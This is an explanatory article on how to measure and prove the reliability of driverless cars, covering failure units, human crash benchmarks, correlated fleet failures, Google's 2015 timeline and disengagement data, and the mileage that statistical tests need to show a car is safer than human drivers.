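# Autonomous vehicle reliability: rare failures, safety claims and insurance

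## What 99.99 percent reliability means for a car

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a road vehicle within set conditions without human supervision. Cars with an ADS already carry paying passengers in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had covered 271.3 million "rider-only" miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the vehicle. The great majority of those miles were uneventful, so arguments about whether such a car is reliable enough are mostly about the very small share that were not, and how much harm occurs during them.

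Driver assistance steers and brakes while a human watches the road and remains responsible. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, sorts its crash reports by those levels. As Open Road Law Blog's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safe* (2022) explains, NHTSA files Level 2 under driver assistance and Levels 3 to 5 under automated driving systems (ADS). Driverless taxis are Level 4, which means the system does all of the driving and no human has to monitor it or respond urgently.

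The operating domain of an automated driving system is the places, road types, speeds and weather its makers built it for. An edge case is a rare situation that the design, training or testing did not adequately cover, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light beside a burst water main. Tail risk is the part of the total risk that comes from events that are very rare, very costly or both.

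### The unit and the failure

Reliability of 99.99 percent means one failure in 10,000, which could describe an excellent car or an undrivable one, depending on what is being counted. Suppose a car averages 25 miles an hour, a trip is five miles long, and the software makes ten driving decisions a second. Suppose also that the fleet drives 4 million miles a week, which is realistic given that Waymo (2026) reported driving over 4 million miles a week in March.

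| 99.99 percent per … | One failure every … | Failures per week in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| decision | 7 miles | 576,000 |
| mile | 10,000 miles | 400 |
| trip | 50,000 miles | 80 |
| hour | 250,000 miles | 16 |

Depending on the unit chosen, 99.99 percent reliability can describe failure rates that differ by a factor of up to 36,000. Miles are the most convenient unit because governments publish road deaths and crashes per mile driven, so the figures below use them. At 99.99 percent reliability per mile, a car fails on average once every 10,000 miles. If failures are independent, the chance that it drives 10,000 miles without one is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 percent.

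What 99.99 percent reliability per mile means also depends on what counts as a failure. If a failure is a needless stop, 400 a week across several cities is a nuisance, though a stop on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine is more serious. If a failure is a crash, the car crashes about 30 times as often as American drivers get into crashes that the police record. If a failure is a death, the same rate over the roughly 3.3 trillion miles Americans drove in 2025 would mean about 330 million deaths, close to the whole US population.

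A car can also do well by one definition and badly by another. A car that stops whenever it is unsure will fail often by the first definition but seldom by the second, and a car that is never driven will have no crashes.

In NHTSA's 2022 data release, 11 of the 392 crashes involving Level 2 vehicles caused death or serious injury. Open Road Law Blog reported this as 0.028 percent, but the correct figure is 2.8 percent. Even that figure can't be used to compare these vehicles with human drivers, because its denominator is reported crashes rather than miles driven.

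### Human drivers in the same terms

Autonomous vehicles are usually compared with a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers adjusted for place and road type. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, calculated one from public crash and mileage records for 2022. All of them worked for Waymo, which benefits when the human rate looks high, but anyone can repeat the calculation from the same records. They counted 10.5 million vehicles in police-reported crashes over 3.2 trillion miles, or 3.29 per million miles. Federal totals for 2024, reprinted by the National Safety Council (NSC), a safety nonprofit, come to 10.9 million vehicles. Dividing by that year's mileage gives 3.3 per million miles, about the same rate as in 2022.

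NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), the official source for deaths, projects 36,640 deaths, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. The table below converts these rates into per-mile percentages. Its last column shows how many events to expect if the fleet, which drives 4 million miles a week, had the same rates as human drivers. "City streets" means passenger vehicles on all roads except freeways, the closest match to where driverless taxis have done most of their driving.

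| Event | Per million miles | One every … | Share of miles without it | Per fleet-week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented 99.99 percent car, any failure | 100 | 10,000 miles | 99.99% | 400 |
| Any damage or injury, city streets, 2022 (two estimates) | 8.94 to 19.8 | 51,000 to 112,000 miles | 99.998% to 99.9991% | 36 to 79 |
| Police-reported crash, city streets, 2022 | 4.10 | 244,000 miles | 99.9996% | 16 |
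| Police-reported crash, all vehicles and roads, 2022 | 3.29 | 304,000 miles | 99.9997% | 13 |
| Crash with any injury, city streets, 2022 (adjusted for underreporting) | 1.76 | 568,000 miles | 99.9998% | 7 |
| Crash with serious injury or death, city streets, 2022 | 0.11 | 9.2 million miles | 99.99999% | one in 2 weeks |
| Fatal crash, city streets, 2022 | 0.018 | 56 million miles | 99.999998% | one in 14 weeks |
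| Death, all vehicles and roads, 2025 | 0.011 | 91 million miles | 99.999999% | one in 23 weeks |

Ordinary drivers complete 99.9997 percent of miles without a police-reported crash. Each step up in crash severity adds roughly another nine to that figure. Percentages are a poor way to measure driving safety because good and dangerous drivers differ in digits that most people round off.

The row for any damage or injury has two figures because most small crashes involving human drivers never reach the police, so nobody knows how many there are. One federal estimate, which Scanlon and colleagues used, is that 60 percent of property-damage crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. A study of drivers whose cars carried cameras and sensors put the property-damage share at 84 percent. Operators of driverless cars must report any contact that causes damage. In 41 percent of Waymo's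 reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Comparing all the contacts reported for driverless cars with only the police-reported crashes of human drivers would make driverless cars look far worse than they are.

Comparisons can also go wrong by confusing crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022, 10.5 million vehicles were in 5.9 million crashes, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. An operator counts each time one of its cars is in a crash, so the matching human figure is 3.29 vehicles per million miles, not 1.86 crashes. Scanlon and colleagues name five published comparisons that used the lower number, which made human drivers look safer than they were. The last two rows of the table differ for the same reason. In 2024, 39,254 people died in 36,297 crashes that involved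 55,620 vehicles. The correct rate per 100 million miles is 1.19 for deaths, 1.10 for fatal crashes and 1.69 for vehicles in fatal crashes.

The official death rate depends on which deaths are counted. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, while NSC's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12. NHTSA counts people who die within 30 days of a crash and NSC counts those who die within a year, which probably explains most of the gap. The 1.02 figure is also not quite comparable with the 1.10 for all of 2025, because the second half of the year tends to be deadlier. In 2025, the rate was 1.05 through June and 1.15 after that.

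Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, points out that national crash rates also include drunk and distracted driving, so an automated car that only matches the average would crash more often than a careful person. He estimates that a sober, rested, attentive and cautious driver crashes at about two-thirds of the average rate, which would be 2.2 police-reported crashes per million miles instead of 3.3.

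### Same crash rate, different harm

Knowing a system's crash rate exactly would still not settle whether it is acceptable. Take two invented systems, A and B. Each drives a billion miles on city streets and has 1,000 crashes, one per million miles, about a quarter of the human police-reported rate on such streets. All of A's crashes are scrapes. B has 982 scrapes and 18 crashes that each kill one person. Let a scrape cost $5,000 and a death $10 million; these prices are invented as well. Expected harm is the number of events of each kind times the harm that one such event does, added up over the kinds:

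- System A: 1,000 × $5,000 = $5 million, or half a cent per mile.
- System B: 982 × $5,000 + 18 × $10 million = $184.9 million, or about 18 cents per mile.

A and B crash equally often, but B does 37 times as much harm. A would have to scrape something 37 times in every million miles to match B's harm, far more often than people do on either estimate in the table. B's harm is an example of tail risk, since about 97 percent of its expected harm comes from fewer than 2 percent of its crashes. Different prices for deaths and dents would change the ratio, but B would still do more harm as long as a death counts for more than a dent.

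B's rate of 18 fatal crashes per billion miles was chosen to match the human rate on city streets. B's owner could therefore truthfully advertise three-quarters fewer crashes than human drivers, even though its cars would be in fatal crashes just as often.

A real system could look like B, because fatal crashes tend to be of different types from minor ones. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), another Waymo paper, sorted human freeway crashes in five metropolitan areas by type. Rear-end collisions made up 45 to 53 percent of police-reported crashes but only 9 to 23 percent of fatal ones. Single-vehicle crashes made up 6 to 12 percent of reported crashes but 21 to 26 percent of fatal ones, and pedestrians were involved in another 9 to 21 percent of fatal crashes. A system that eliminated rear-end collisions and changed nothing else would therefore cut reported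 freeway crashes by about half but fatal ones by less than a quarter. The paper warns that performance in low-severity situations may not predict high-severity outcomes. Its data on human crashes can't establish whether any given ADS has B's profile, but they do show that few minor crashes need not mean few deaths.

### Harm that an average hides

Expected harm is also an average, over everyone on the road. Suppose that human drivers, over some distance, cause 1,000 injury crashes, 60 of which involve a cyclist. An ADS takes over, prevents 80 percent of the other 940 and doubles the cyclist crashes. The new total is 188 plus 120, or 308. Injury crashes have fallen by 69 percent, and cycling near these cars has become twice as dangerous. (Waymo publishes separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and reports large reductions for each.)

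Harm from human-driven traffic is already spread this unevenly. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024*, from NHTSA (2026), reports 2.42 million people injured. Based on that total and the counts in *Quick Facts 2024*, a federal statistics sheet, motorcyclists were under 4 percent of the injured but 16 percent of the dead. Total deaths fell by 6.7 percent in 2025, yet cyclist deaths rose by 4 percent to 1,148, according to Potter in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*.

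Fatality rates for human drivers vary by place. NHTSA's projected rates for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. On freeways, Scanlon and colleagues found 5 vehicles in fatal crashes per billion miles in Phoenix and 14 in Atlanta. An automated driving system with a rate of 14 would match Atlanta's drivers but have nearly three times the rate of Phoenix's.

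The mix of miles matters inside a single city as well. A hypothetical car might fail once in 10 million miles on ordinary roads but once in 1,000 miles on flooded ones. If one mile in a thousand is flooded, the car averages about 1.1 failures per million miles, and 91 percent of those failures happen on flooded roads. If the company expands to a rainier city where one mile in a hundred is flooded, the failure rate there is about nine times higher with the same software. A car's reliability figure therefore applies only to the operating domain in which it was measured.

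### Failures that arrive together

Human drivers mostly fail one at a time. A drowsy driver in Phoenix has no effect on a driver in Austin. But cars in a driverless fleet run the same software, often with the same maps and remote services, so a single fault or event can make many of them fail together. This is called correlated failure, and a per-mile or per-day average does not show it.

If each car in a fleet of 3,000 stalls in traffic on one day in 10,000, each is 99.99 percent reliable per day, and the fleet will average 0.3 stalls a day, or about two a week. If the stalls are independent, the chance of ten or more on the same day is roughly one in a trillion, and a couple of tow trucks can handle them. If the stalls instead share a cause, such as the loss of a service that all the cars need, the average is still 0.3 a day, but no car stalls on 9,999 days out of 10,000 and all 3,000 stall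 on the remaining day.

What changes is the spread around the average. For *n* cars that each fail with probability *p*, where every pair of cars has the same correlation *ρ* (0 for independence, 1 for always failing together), the variance of the daily number of failures is

*n p* (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) *ρ*].

The variance here rises from 0.3 when *ρ* is 0 to about 900 when *ρ* is 1. A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice by watching any two cars, but it multiplies the variance by 31 because the factor *n* − 1 grows with the fleet. Adding cars therefore makes the worst day worse even if each car stays just as reliable.

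A software fault shared across a fleet can do worse than stall cars. If a perception fault makes the software misjudge one unusual kind of trailer, every vehicle on that release will misjudge the trailer when it meets one. The crashes are correlated because they share a cause, even if they happen on different days, and they continue until someone finds it. The company can then correct the whole fleet with one update, which no one can do for human drivers, but a mistake in that update will also reach every car.

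## Forecasts and demonstrations: the 2015 Google timeline

In 2015 no company ran a driverless fleet whose failures anyone could count, so anyone judging the technology's reliability had to rely on forecasts, demonstration rides and a few test reports. The best-remembered forecast came from Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo the following year. In his March 2015 talk at the TED conference in Vancouver, *How a driverless car sees the road*, Urmson said that his older son was 11 and could get a driver's license in four and a half years. "My team and I are committed to making sure that doesn't happen," he added, and the audience laughed.

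Four and a half years from that talk is September 2019. Urmson stated this commitment as a joke, moments after he had raised the question of how soon Google could bring the car out and answered that it was "hard to say because it's a really complicated problem."

The press made a forecast on Urmson's behalf. ITPro ran the unqualified headline *Self-driving cars will be on the roads by 2020*. The article said he was urging his team to make the cars "mainstream", a word he had not used on stage, in time for his son's driving test. By January 2016, The Christian Science Monitor's *Google's self-driving cars still need humans, says company report* reported that Google aimed to release the cars to the public by 2020.

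Urmson was partly responsible for this. At a Google press event that autumn, someone asked him when people could buy such a car. He replied that he had a 12-year-old son and "My goal is for him not to need a driver's license" (Levin, 2015, *Google's self-driving cars are coming sooner than you think*). Levin took this to mean four years, since Californians can get a license at 16. A goal is weaker than a commitment, but this time Urmson was answering a direct question about timing, so it seems fair to hold him to roughly 2019.

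Urmson was also pursuing a harder goal than most carmakers, a car that could drive without a human. In 2013 Google had lent self-driving cars to 100 employees from outside the project and told them to keep watching the road. One of them turned round at 65 miles an hour to get a laptop and a charging cable out of his bag. Urmson concluded that drivers become less reliable as the technology improves, and that Google should skip driver assistance. That left Google with nothing to sell until the car could drive on its own.

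In his talk, he estimated how hard that would be. American drivers make a mistake that leads to an accident about once in 100,000 miles, he said, while a self-driving system makes about 1,000 decisions per mile. A system with the same accident rate would therefore make about 100 million decisions per accident. If every wrong decision caused an accident, the system would have to get 99.999999 percent of its decisions right to match human drivers. The real requirement is looser, because a car that decides ten times a second can often correct a bad decision with the next one.

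### Google's test record in 2015

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report disengagements, which occur when the human takes over or the system hands back control. Google's first report covered about 424,000 miles from September 2014 to November 2015 and listed 341 disengagements. The software detected a fault and handed over control in 272 of them, and the test driver took over for safety reasons in the other 69.

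Brad Templeton, a consultant who had earlier worked on Google's car, went through the numbers in Robohub's *Google's detailed intervention rates reveal the real unsolved problem of robocars* (2016). The distance between detected faults rose from about 785 miles to about 5,300 over the period. The share of miles without such a fault rose from 99.87 to 99.98 percent, so by this measure Google's car had not yet reached 99.99 percent per mile.

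For each of the 69 driver takeovers, Google worked out what would have happened had the driver done nothing. It concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 cases. In two of those it would have hit a traffic cone, and reckless driving by other people would have caused three others. Eight of the 13 came in the first 53,000 miles and five in the next 370,000, so the rate fell from one in about 6,600 miles to one in 74,000.

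Templeton compared this with one police-reported accident per 500,000 miles for human drivers. He had counted crashes instead of crashed vehicles, and the comparable figure is nearer one per 300,000 miles. He also mentioned suggestions that people hit something as often as once in 100,000 miles if curbs and parking-lot scrapes are included. The cars' rate of one event per 74,000 miles looked close to that. But five events are too few to establish a precise rate, and the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from one in 32,000 miles to one in 228,000. The cars had also driven in easy conditions, in California weather without snow.

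Urmson's goal was therefore ambitious in 2015 but not absurd. In Consumer Watchdog's *Google's Own Robot Car Disengagement Report Shows Need for Driver Behind Wheel*, the advocacy group's John Simpson used the same report to ask how Google could propose a car with no steering wheel or brakes when its own technology had handed control back 272 times. Urmson answered, in a USA Today story that Consumer Watchdog reprinted as *Google Car's Computer Got Smarter In 2015*, that "the numbers are going down." That was true of the detected faults and the would-be collisions, but Templeton noticed that driver takeovers as a whole were becoming more frequent, with 29 of the 69 in the last five months.

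### What a disengagement count leaves out

Each company decided for itself which disengagements mattered. Google left out those it considered inconsequential, such as a driver taking a break or leaving the roads under test. Tesla reported none, which Robohub presumed was because the company defined its cars as having no fully autonomous mode. Nissan reported 106 in 1,485 miles. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* added up the following year's reports. Waymo drove over 95 percent of the miles and reported 124 of the 2,578 disengagements, while the other eight companies together averaged one every 14 miles or less. Some of that gap was skill, but nobody can say how much, because the companies did not all count disengagements the same way.

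A more serious omission is any fault that the system does not detect. The 272 handovers happened because the software detected a problem. If it misreads a scene with high confidence, it keeps driving. An alert test driver will catch some of these errors, which are then counted among the takeovers, but a driver can react only to what the car visibly does. Templeton's worst case was a car that swerves into oncoming traffic without detecting any problem.

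A falling count of reported handovers can hide errors that the software doesn't detect. Suppose that over some distance a car makes 100 dangerous errors, detects 90 of them and hands over each time. Engineers study the 90 and eliminate 81. The next report shows nine, a tenfold improvement. But the ten undetected errors remain, so the true total has fallen only about fivefold, from 100 to 19, and more than half of the remaining errors are undetected. These become much more dangerous when the test driver is removed, because the car can pull over after an error it detects, but nobody is there to correct one it misses.

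A company could also lower its count by making the software less likely to flag a fault, which would make the car worse. Nothing suggests that Google did this, but no one could have detected it from the count alone.

The count also depends on where the cars drove. Waymo drove the vast majority of its 2016 California test miles on ordinary streets in and around Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters. Moving the cars to harder streets would have raised the count even if the software had improved, and Urmson himself warned that, for this reason, the rate of would-be collisions might not keep falling.

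### Scoring the forecast

Whether Urmson was right depends on what he is supposed to have promised.

| Reading of the forecast | By September 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless car carries a passenger on a public road | Met | One ride in Austin, autumn 2015 |
| Some customers ride with nobody at the wheel | Missed by about two months | Chandler, Arizona, November 2019 |
| Any member of the public can take such a ride somewhere | Missed by about a year | Phoenix area, October 2020 |
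| People can buy a driverless car | Missed | Waymo sells rides, not cars |
| Driverless cars are generally available | Missed | Several American cities by 2026 |
| A 16-year-old has no need of a license | Missed | Still a forecast in 2026 |

Waymo narrowly missed the 2015 timeline with a driverless service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, open to a few hundred people in its early rider program. A TechCrunch story excerpted in Slashdot's *Waymo's Completely Driverless Cars Are Now Picking Up Passengers* explained that riders could not request a driverless car and got one only if it happened to be nearby. The public service that followed in October 2020 had no such restriction. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Dmitri Dolgov*, an interview with Waymo's chief technology officer, the host called the public service an incredible accomplishment of engineering. The praise was reasonable, but the service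 still covered only part of one metropolitan area.

Roboticist Rodney Brooks (2023), a long-time skeptic, keeps a chart of the dates that industry executives had given, as of March 2017, for the arrival of driverless cars. In his January 2023 review, he found that every prediction whose date had passed was wrong. That is harsh if service in one city counts as arrival, because Phoenix had it by then. But most people who read the headlines would have expected to be able to use a driverless car themselves, and his verdict is fair by that standard.

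Urmson revised his view before the deadline. By then he had left Google and founded Aurora, another self-driving company. In the spring of 2018, TribLive's *Aurora CEO Chris Urmson says self-driving tech too important not to succeed* reported his vision for 2028, in which traffic deaths would be down 5 percent, with a little luck. In June 2019, three months before his son's four and a half years were up, he gave Slate a new timetable, which Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* excerpts. He expected robot cars in a handful of cities in about five to ten years and everywhere in about 30 to 50, which means roughly 2049 to 2069. They have reached a handful of cities on schedule.

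The claim about licenses is still being made, though its first deadline has passed. Fore (2026), in *The end of the driver's license*, reported that Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president, expects nobody to need one in 15 to 20 years. The predicted wait was four and a half years in 2015 and is now at least 15, although the cars have improved enormously. Macdonald also has a commercial interest in the prediction, because Uber sells rides. The company's nearer plans are much smaller. It expects to offer robotaxis in 15 cities by the end of 2026, according to Kurir's *Vozačke dozvole odlaze u prošlost*, a Serbian news report.

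Whether people still need a driver's license is a poor test of driverless technology. In his full remarks, reported in International Business Times' *Uber Executives Predict No One Will Own A Car*, Macdonald counts on bikes, scooters and public transportation as well as driverless cars. Many people in dense cities already manage without a license, and a farmer may need one long after driverless taxis have become excellent.

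### From a good ride to a product

Google demonstrated a driverless ride in 2015, five years before Waymo opened a driverless service to the public. Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, had sat in the driver's seat of a Google Prius in 2012 with a test driver beside him and a police escort, and rode again in 2014 in a closed parking lot. In the autumn of 2015 he rode alone through everyday traffic on an Austin street. Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) calls this trip the world's first fully driverless ride on public roads.

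A ride like that proves that the car can complete the trip once, but it is weak evidence of reliability, because a mediocre car will usually complete a short trip too. If a car needs a rescue once every 785 miles, as Google's did in late 2014 by its count of detected faults, it will finish a five-mile ride without one 99.4 percent of the time. At one rescue every 5,300 miles, the chance is 99.9 percent. A passenger could not tell these cars apart from one such ride, but a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would need about 5,100 rescues a week at the first rate and about 750 at the second.

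Video clips have the same weakness, and the company also chooses which ones to show. Urmson showed his audience a Google car slowing for a woman in an electric wheelchair who was chasing a duck in circles on the road. The clip showed that the car had coped with a situation nobody had planned for, but the audience couldn't tell how many other odd situations had gone badly. Levin, who rode in two prototypes that autumn and came away impressed, wrote that Google seemed likely to reach the market far sooner than most auto executives expected, but their forecast of a decade or more was closer for cars that people could buy.

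Andrej Karpathy, who led the computer-vision team for Tesla's driver assistance until 2022, explained the delay to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. He called self-driving a "march of nines," in which each further nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work. Demonstrations don't impress him, because a product still has to work in real conditions, and all the pockets of behavior that fail there need patching. He described the deployments of driverless cars at the time as still "pretty minimal."

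His rule is easy to write down. If each nine takes an amount of work *w*, and the failure rate starts at *f₀*, then after total work *W* the rate is

*f* = *f₀* × 10^(−*W*/*w*).

Raising reliability from 90 to 99 percent per mile prevents 90 failures in every 1,000 miles, while raising it from 99.99 to 99.999 percent takes the same effort and prevents only nine in every 100,000. To anyone riding in its cars, a team on this curve would seem to have stopped making progress, even though it was still improving at the same rate. The rule works whether the team counts failures per mile or per trip, because a tenfold reduction adds one nine either way.

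The work per nine may not stay constant, because it depends on how quickly frequency falls from the most common kind of edge case to the rarest. If engineers fix the most common kinds first, and each kind is 20 percent rarer than the one before, about ten fixes add a nine and the next ten add another, as Karpathy's rule requires. If the frequencies instead fall with the square of the rank, the tenth kind is a hundredth as common as the first. Fixing ten kinds then leaves about 6 percent of the failures, fixing 100 leaves 0.6 percent, and each new nine takes ten times as many fixes as the last. Both patterns look much the same early on. Real engineering is messier than either, since one change can fix many kinds of case at once or break something that used to work.

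Google's reports allow a rough check. The average distance between disengagements was about 1,240 miles in the first report. In the second, which covered the year to November 2016, it was about 5,130 miles, according to figures in IEEE Spectrum. That is a gain of 0.6 of a nine in about 13 months. At the same pace, the distance would have reached 244,000 miles, the average distance human drivers travel between police-reported crashes on city streets, around the middle of 2019.

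That date is very close to both Urmson's deadline and the first rides in Chandler, but the match is probably luck. Most disengagements would not have ended in a crash. Google's estimate of would-be collisions was already one in 74,000 miles in 2015, and extrapolating from that would have given a much earlier date. Almost any curve can also be fitted to two data points. And Karpathy's rule is about work, which the reports do not measure. A company that doubles its engineering staff might gain a nine in half the time with the same amount of work.

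The march of nines is an experienced engineer's observation, and nobody has confirmed it by measurement. It may underestimate the work that the later nines take. Engineers have to find a failure before they can fix it, and each nine makes the remaining failures ten times rarer. A test fleet that fails once every 5,000 miles will have about ten failures in 50,000 miles, but one that fails once every 5 million miles has to drive about 50 million to have ten. The work per nine can stay constant only if the supply of test miles, real or simulated, grows about tenfold with each nine, or if engineers find another way to discover what the car gets wrong.

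## Statistical theory: how many miles prove a failure is rare

A test fleet can drive tens of millions of miles without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than human drivers, who average about 91 million miles per death. A record without deaths gives a statistical upper limit on the death rate, but the limit is loose unless the record covers a great many miles.

Suppose deaths in a car's crashes happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate of *λ* per mile. The number of deaths in *n* miles then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. The chance of exactly *k* deaths is

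*P*(*k*) = e^(−*λn*) × (*λn*)^*k* / *k*!

For no deaths at all, this is e^(−*λn*). A tester who wants 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *λ* has to drive far enough that a car with rate *λ* would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−*λn*) equal to 0.05 gives the zero-failure bound:

*n* = −ln(0.05) / *λ*, or about 3 / *λ*.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied a nearly identical formula to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to drive that far. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week, Waymo's pace in March 2026, would need about 16 months. Waymo's driverless total came close to 275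 million miles in June 2026, but that threshold applies only if there have been no deaths and the car has not changed over those miles.

At a confidence level of 95 percent, a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass the test one time in 20. This does not mean that a car that passes is 95 percent likely to be safe. The level is a choice, and Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50 percent for components. A 50 percent level would cut the distance to 64 million miles, but a car as deadly as human drivers would then pass half the time.

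A car that is safer than human drivers can also fail the test of driving 275 million miles without a death. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22 percent chance of passing, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74 percent chance. Failing is therefore weak evidence that a car is dangerous.

### After the first death

A death does not make proof impossible, but it raises the number of miles. The tester now needs the chance of zero deaths plus the chance of one death to equal 5 percent:

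e^(−*λn*) × (1 + *λn*) = 0.05.

The solution is *λn* = 4.74, which is 435 million miles at the human rate. Two deaths raise the requirement to 578 million miles, and ten raise it to 1.56 billion. Human drivers would have about 17 deaths over that distance, so a fleet with ten would only just pass.

These figures hold only if the tester decides in advance how many deaths to allow. Suppose a company plans to drive 275 million miles, has one death and extends the test to 435 million. A car as deadly as human drivers then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5 to 7.6 percent. Further extensions would raise it again.

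ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards caused by a system's limitations rather than broken parts, uses the zero-failure bound to set the distance a test must cover. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that if a serious enough failure occurs before the end, the developer must modify the system and start a new test. Extending the old test would make the stated confidence false.

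### Where the billions come from

Kalra and Paddock's most quoted figures are much larger because they concern harder questions, such as how far a fleet must drive to estimate its death rate to within 20 percent. As a share of the count, the uncertainty in a count of *x* deaths is about 1.96/√*x*, which falls to 20 percent when *x* is 96. At the death rate of human drivers, 96 deaths would be expected in 8.8 billion miles.

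The other question is how far a fleet must drive to show that it is better than human drivers. If *λ₀* is the human death rate and *λ₁* the car's true rate, the distance for 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of success is approximately

*n* = *λ₁* × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (*λ₀* − *λ₁*)]².

For a car that is 20 percent safer than human drivers, this comes to 11 billion miles. Five billion miles would give only an even chance of proving the car safer. Because the required mileage is divided by the square of the gap between the two rates, smaller improvements take far more miles to prove, and a car that is 5 percent safer would need 215 billion.

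Large improvements take far fewer miles to prove. The formula becomes unreliable when few deaths are expected, but an exact Poisson calculation shows that a car with a death rate 80 percent lower than that of human drivers needs about 580 million miles for a good chance of proving itself better. The fleet in RAND's example would need 26 years to drive that far, while a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would need less than three years.

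Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* cited the RAND study in December 2025, and an argument about it followed on a mailing list for safety engineers. Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, called the study's estimate of 400 years for 8.8 billion miles "just silly," because 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can prove before mass operation, which is also what an aviation regulator needs to know about a new airliner. Jones is right that a large fleet gathers evidence quickly, but it exposes the public to a risk that nobody has yet measured.

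### What has to stay the same

The calculation assumes that deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, and that the software and roads do not change. The bound still holds even if a car's death rate differs between dry freeways and wet city streets, as long as the test has the same mix of roads and weather as the later service.

Testing on easy roads makes the test easier to pass. According to Driverless Future, a website about the technology, interstate highways carried about a quarter of American traffic in 2015 but had only about 12 percent of the fatal crashes. If a car exactly as deadly as human drivers on every type of road drove its 275 million miles entirely on interstates, its chance of passing would be about 24 percent instead of 5.

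Deaths are not independent when they come in groups. One crash can kill several people, and one fault in shared software can cause several crashes. If deaths come in groups of three, the groups are a third as frequent as the deaths, so the fleet must drive three times as far, about 825 million miles, to rule out the same death rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for this by adding a second unknown to the model, the probability that a failure follows directly after another failure.

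The human rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock treated the 2013 figure as exact to keep the required mileage as low as possible. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has written widely on automated vehicle safety, adds that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering baseline. For example, they could compare their cars' record in low-risk conditions with a human average that includes high-risk ones.

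Software changes are the most serious problem. Koopman (2025) wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every update potentially invalidates the experience gathered before it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) found three software versions in Waymo's crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026, when the fleet drove an estimated 116 million miles in four cities. That is an average of less than 40 million miles per version. Even with no deaths, 40 million miles would rule out only death rates above about seven times the human rate.

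Starting again from zero with each version is too strict, because most of what made the old version safe probably carries over. Driverless Future argues that updates are in fact a reason for optimism, because a developer can fix or ground the whole fleet as soon as one car reveals a defect. That is true, but it is not evidence that a particular fix worked. The journal version of RAND's study, Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, warns that improving the cars during a test may mean that still more miles are necessary, because the car at the end is not the one that drove most of them. (The journal version also discloses that Kalra's husband or wife was an engineer on Google's driverless car project, and that Google had no influence on the work.)

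Some engineers try to use a falling failure rate as evidence of safety, with reliability growth models that fit a curve to the rate and extend it. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) combines such a model, in which the rate falls as a power of the distance driven, with the zero-failure bound. In its example, a target of half an assumed human rate, with a safety factor of two, requires 844 million miles without a failure. Growth curves are useful for planning a test program but are poor evidence of safety, because a curve fitted to past failures cannot show whether the next update will introduce a new failure.

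### Counting every crash

Driverless Future's main objection to RAND is that deaths are the wrong thing to count. Crashes are far more common, so a fleet can show much sooner that it has fewer of them. The site's own figures, for 2015, use the same zero-failure formula:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal crash | 1.03 | 291 million |
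| Crash with injury or death | 56 | 5.4 million |
| Police-reported crash | 201 | 1.5 million |
| Any crash, if half go unreported | 402 | 745,000 |

Kalra and Paddock agree that a few million miles of driving could demonstrate reliability as measured by reported injuries or crashes. They calculate 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. The dispute is about whether a low crash rate is evidence of a low death rate.

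Driverless Future argues that a car much better than people at avoiding ordinary crashes is probably also better at avoiding fatal ones, and that it is hard to think of a plausible reason why it would not be. But the mix of crash types is one plausible reason, since a car that eliminated only rear-end collisions would reduce freeway crashes much more than freeway deaths. In the Center for Auto Safety interview *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, Koopman objected to calling a fleet safer, in the sense of saving lives, based on evidence about minor crashes. By his recollection, Waymo had then driven 25 or 30 million miles, while human drivers average roughly 100 million miles per death.

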